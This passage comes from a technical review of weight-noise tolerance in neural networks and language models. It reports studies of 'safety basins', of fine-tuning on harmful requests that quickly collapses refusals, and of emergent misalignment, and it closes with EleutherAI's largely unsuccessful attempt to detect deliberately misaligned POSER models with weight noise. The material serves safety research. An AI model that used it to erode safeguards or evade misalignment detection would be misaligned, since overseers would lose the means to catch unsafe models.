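| Labels: wrong or random | Observed | Huang and colleagues, Mason-Williams and colleagues | Yes |
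| Amount of data | Observed | Fan and colleagues | No, the reverse |
| Extra term rewarding sharpness | Manipulated | Han and colleagues | Yes |

The table has no row for architecture because flatness is hard to compare across architectures. Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude such comparisons on the grounds that each architecture has its own loss landscape. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that pooling different architectures can reverse trends.

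Experiments with wrong labels give the most consistent support for the claim that flatter minima generalise better, but wrong labels also change the function the network has to learn. Adding training data reverses the correlation, because the network generalises better while the region of weights that preserves its behaviour shrinks. Both patterns fit the idea that sharpness mainly reflects how closely the class boundaries have to follow the training examples.

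The manipulations do not isolate flatness either. SAM changes the whole course of training, and Han and colleagues' term acts on the predictions. Rescaling the weights changes some measures of flatness but not the test error. An experiment that changes test error has to change the function the network computes, so it can at best hold other likely causes constant. Mason-Williams and colleagues matched the starting weights and the order of the data. Matching training loss and confidence as well would remove the most obvious remaining explanation for their results and Han and colleagues'.

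## Random weight noise in language models

A large language model can answer questions, do arithmetic, write code and refuse dangerous requests. A change to its weights may damage one of these abilities and leave the others intact. If a region is defined by the drop in the model's score on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the same anchor has a different region for each ability. A KL region measured on ordinary text, like the one behind the Pythia 31M estimate, doesn't distinguish between these abilities.

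In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared these regions in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They used four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model refuses.

The random direction δ has one number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The model's score is measured at θ + αδ for increasing values of α, where θ is the trained weights. At α = 0.003, a typical weight moves by about 0.003. With 7 billion weights, the step's length is 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251.

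Small steps had no effect on most scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to α = 0.001, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at α = 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave nearly identical results.

Chen and colleagues call such a region a basin. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

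### What the width measures

Chen and colleagues define a σ-basin by adding independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every weight. The model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if

S(θ) − average of S(θ + ε) ≤ τ,

where S is the score and τ is a small tolerated drop. The size of the basin is σ, which corresponds to the radius in a typical random direction. A model with a larger σ therefore need not have a region with more volume.

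The exact width of the weight region that preserves safety in Qwen2.5-7B is uncertain. Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 in their main example, but they also report that over 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01, and that the average score stays above 0.9 at σ = 0.03.

The basin's floor is flat partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong, so a small change in the model's probabilities doesn't affect the score until it changes an answer. Chen and colleagues found a smooth curve instead of a basin when they used a benchmark based on likelihoods. They argue that the right-or-wrong threshold doesn't fully explain the flat floor. They asked nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help with hacking a government database, always taking the most probable next token. On this one prompt, the noise changed the wording of the refusals they quote, but all nine copies refused.

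Chen and colleagues report that basins widen during pretraining (the initial training on a large text collection), whereas Scherlis and Belrose had earlier found that the local volume of Pythia 31M fell. The choice of cost function may also explain this apparent conflict, because a KL region excludes networks whose outputs drift from the anchor's, even if their answers remain correct.

### Worst-case directions and fine-tuning

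Moving the weights in a random direction does much less damage than moving them the same distance in the worst direction. Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the direction that does the most damage at a given distance. Every ability collapsed in all three models at the smallest distance they tested along that direction.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a trained model on new data, moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor the worst possible. To compare fine-tuning with noise, Chen and colleagues moved the weights along the direction of each fine-tuning run, using the same distances as the random steps.

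| Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B | Effect of moving in that direction | Distance the run moved |
|---|---|---|
| Official further-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Safety lasts about as long as under random noise | 152 |
| Alpaca, a set of general instructions | Scores fall sooner | 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | Safety collapses quickly, other abilities last | 0.071 |

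The distance a run moves the weights therefore does not reliably predict the damage. The AdvBench run moved them about 3,500 times less than random noise with σ = 0.003 does, but in a direction that harms safety. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but by their measure one of their own examples lies outside it. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained further is 359 from the original, and the basin's radius is 251.

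They also examined emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was much narrower along the gradient for insecure code than along the gradient for secure code, while the general knowledge basin was similarly wide along both. This fits the observation that such models stay capable as they become unsafe, but it does not explain why the gradient for insecure code points in a direction that harms safety.

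### A bound on the damage from fine-tuning

Noise tolerance does give a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. Let p be the average score of the original model under noise of strength σ, and let D be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, then

average score after fine-tuning, with noise ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The result comes from randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that classifiers resist small changes to their inputs. Chen and colleagues apply it to weights.

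The noisy copies of a model form a cloud in weight space, and fine-tuning shifts the centre of the cloud by D. In the worst case, all the good settings lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. If the good side holds 90% of the original cloud, the boundary is 1.28σ from the cloud's centre. If D = σ, the shift reduces that distance to 0.28σ, and the good side then holds 61% of the cloud.

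This guarantee is far too weak for real fine-tuning. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed average score is 0.61 after a shift of 0.003 and 0.02 after a shift of 0.01. Even the AdvBench run moved the weights by 0.071, where the bound is practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all the fine-tuning runs they measured lie outside the guaranteed region, whose radius they put at about 0.01.

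The bound is weak because fine-tuning may follow a single direction, and the cloud extends only about 0.003 along any single direction, although a noisy copy lies about 251 from the centre. The two lengths differ by a factor of √N, about 84,000 here. The guarantee is also for models that receive fresh noise after fine-tuning, so it applies to the fine-tuned model without noise only if that model's score is close to the average score of its noisy copies.

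### Does noise tolerance predict forgetting?

Chen and colleagues also make the empirical claim that ordinary fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models with 127 million weights, adding Gaussian noise to the weights before computing each gradient, a method they call GO. After 300,000 steps, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on the original kind of text from 2.94 to 3.49 in a normally trained model, and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the GO model. The GO model learned the new task at nearly the same rate.

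In shorter runs, they compared GO with other training methods. The table gives each method's loss on the original kind of text before any change, after noise with σ = 0.035, and at the largest fine-tuning distance they list for C4, a collection of web text. Continuous dropout adds random noise to the values passed between layers.

| Training method | No change | Noise, distance 394 | Fine-tuning on C4, distance 3.9 |
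|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| SAM, radius 1.0 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 |
| Continuous dropout, strength 0.1 | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 |

GO did best on both tests, which supports the idea that training for noise tolerance reduces forgetting. But the dropout model contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that noise tolerance and forgetting correspond strictly, because it tolerated noise much better than the AdamW model and still forgot more. By the distances they list, fine-tuning on C4 did more damage than random noise in all four models, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. The damage from random noise is therefore not an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning at equal distance.

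### Noise that improves a task

Random noise can also raise a model's score on a task, even at a minimum of the pretraining loss. Pretraining minimises an average over many tasks, so a minimum that is flat for the average may lie on a slope for each task. Suppose one weight x has the loss (x − 1)² on one task and (x + 1)² on another. The average is lowest at x = 0, where both losses are 1. Moving x to 0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21, while the average rises only to 1.01.

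In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise with σ = 0.005 to the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 models and counted how many of 500 noisy copies did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. These figures count ties as successes, so a model that barely reacts to noise would also get a high share. But the share of copies that improved by a clear margin, such as 5%, also rose with size.

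The copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others, as in the example with one weight. Gan and Isola describe the region around a large model's weights as a thicket of specialists. They suggest that varied training data are important. A small network trained to continue several kinds of curve had useful variants nearby, while one trained only on straight lines had very little variety nearby.

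They built a training method, RandOpt, on this finding:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the model.
2. Score each copy on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, let these 50 vote on the answer.

*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) contrasts this with evolution strategies, which also score random perturbations but combine all the scores into one step for a single model. RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods with the same training compute. The comparison favours RandOpt because it uses 50 answers per question, while the other methods usually used one.

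Part of the gain from RandOpt is superficial. Qwen2.5-3B reached 86.7% on GSM8K with it, of which 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then obtained similar ones without changing the model's weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, with higher logits for more probable tokens. Dufour and colleagues made each "copy" of the model by adding a fixed random number to each token's logit, so one copy might slightly favour a word throughout that another might avoid. They then selected 50 copies and let them vote, as in RandOpt.

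The table compares the two methods on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using 5,000 copies for each. The last column shows results for a simpler method, in which the original model answers each question 50 times with some randomness and the most common answer is used.

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
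| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| MBPP, programming | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| USPTO, chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Across four models and seven tasks, the difference between weight noise and logit noise was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases. For this model, voting alone accounts for most of the gain on the first four tasks in the table. Weaker models benefit more from selection. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on Countdown rose from 12.5% to 24.9% with voting alone, and to 33.2% with weight noise and selection.

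The best single noisy copy of OLMo was also less skilled at Countdown than it first appeared. It beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. An accuracy of 67% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the best of thousands of copies can score well above its true accuracy by chance. On new questions, the selected copies averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%.

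Dufour and colleagues also looked for a common direction among the selected copies and found that the copies' directions were no more alike than random ones. This test was very unlikely to detect one, because even if every selected copy lay three standard deviations along the same useful axis, the average cosine between their directions would rise by only about 9/N, or roughly one in a billion. Dufour and colleagues show that the success of RandOpt is weak evidence for useful structure in weight space, but they do not rule out such structure, and their language experiments only cover models with up to 7 billion weights.

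*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) likewise reports that the benefit of selected weight noise depends on the task and architecture. In its example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best weight perturbation improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 4.7 points, while a random shift of the model's activations (the values passed between its layers) improved it by 5.7 points.

### Looking for misaligned models

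If weight noise affects some behaviours more than others, it might help detect models that behave well only on the surface. EleutherAI tested this idea with POSER, a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models and aligned ones for comparison. The researchers expected a model pursuing a hidden strategy to depend on more delicate computations, so that small changes to its weights would alter its behaviour more and its local volume would be smaller.

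The original POSER study had already distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones very well by adding random noise to their activations rather than their weights. EleutherAI confirmed that strong activation noise at layer 15 changed the outputs of misaligned models more than those of aligned ones.

To perturb the weights, EleutherAI used Tyche with 25 random directions, scaling each until the KL divergence reached a target such as 0.01 nats. The misaligned models now changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and the volume estimates separated the two groups poorly however the researchers interpreted them. The two methods still disagreed when the researchers restricted the weight noise to layer 15 and used the same measure of change for both.

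### Looking for unusual inputs

EleutherAI's second test compared inputs to a single model. The task was mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag inputs that a model handles in an unusual way internally, even if its answer looks normal. For each input, the researchers measured how far the weights could move before the output changed by a set amount, and used this to compute a local volume. They treated inputs with small volumes as suspicious.

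They measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two unusual inputs score 9 and 4 and three normal ones score 7, 3 and 2, the unusual input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

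| Method | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 8 |
| Volume vector | 0.572 | 10 |
| Best activation-based method | 0.762 | 10 |

A score below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards. Unusual inputs typically had larger local volumes than normal ones, so weight noise affected them less. Treating large volumes as suspicious would raise the score from 0.380 to 0.620, which is still well below 0.762. The reversed rule would also need a test on new datasets, because it would have been chosen after seeing these results.

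The volume-vector method uses the same set of random directions for every input and lists how far the weights can move along each. It flags an input as suspicious if its list differs greatly from those of trusted inputs, without assuming that unusual inputs have small volumes. The method did only slightly better than guessing.

These tests are evidence against using random weight noise as a practical detector, but the true volumes could still carry information, since the estimates may be far too low. Larger changes to the weights might also give a different result, because the activation test separated the POSER models only under strong noise, while a target of 0.01 nats allows only a small change in behaviour. The POSER models had been trained to be misaligned, so models that develop hidden goals in another way could react differently.

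EleutherAI nevertheless decided not to pursue local volume further, citing these results and its failure to find the expected trends in random networks. More generally, the researchers argued that individual weights have no clear meaning, so knowing that a model is sensitive to changes in them explains little about its behaviour. Training data can be read and understood, so the group turned to data attribution, which studies how a model's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from.
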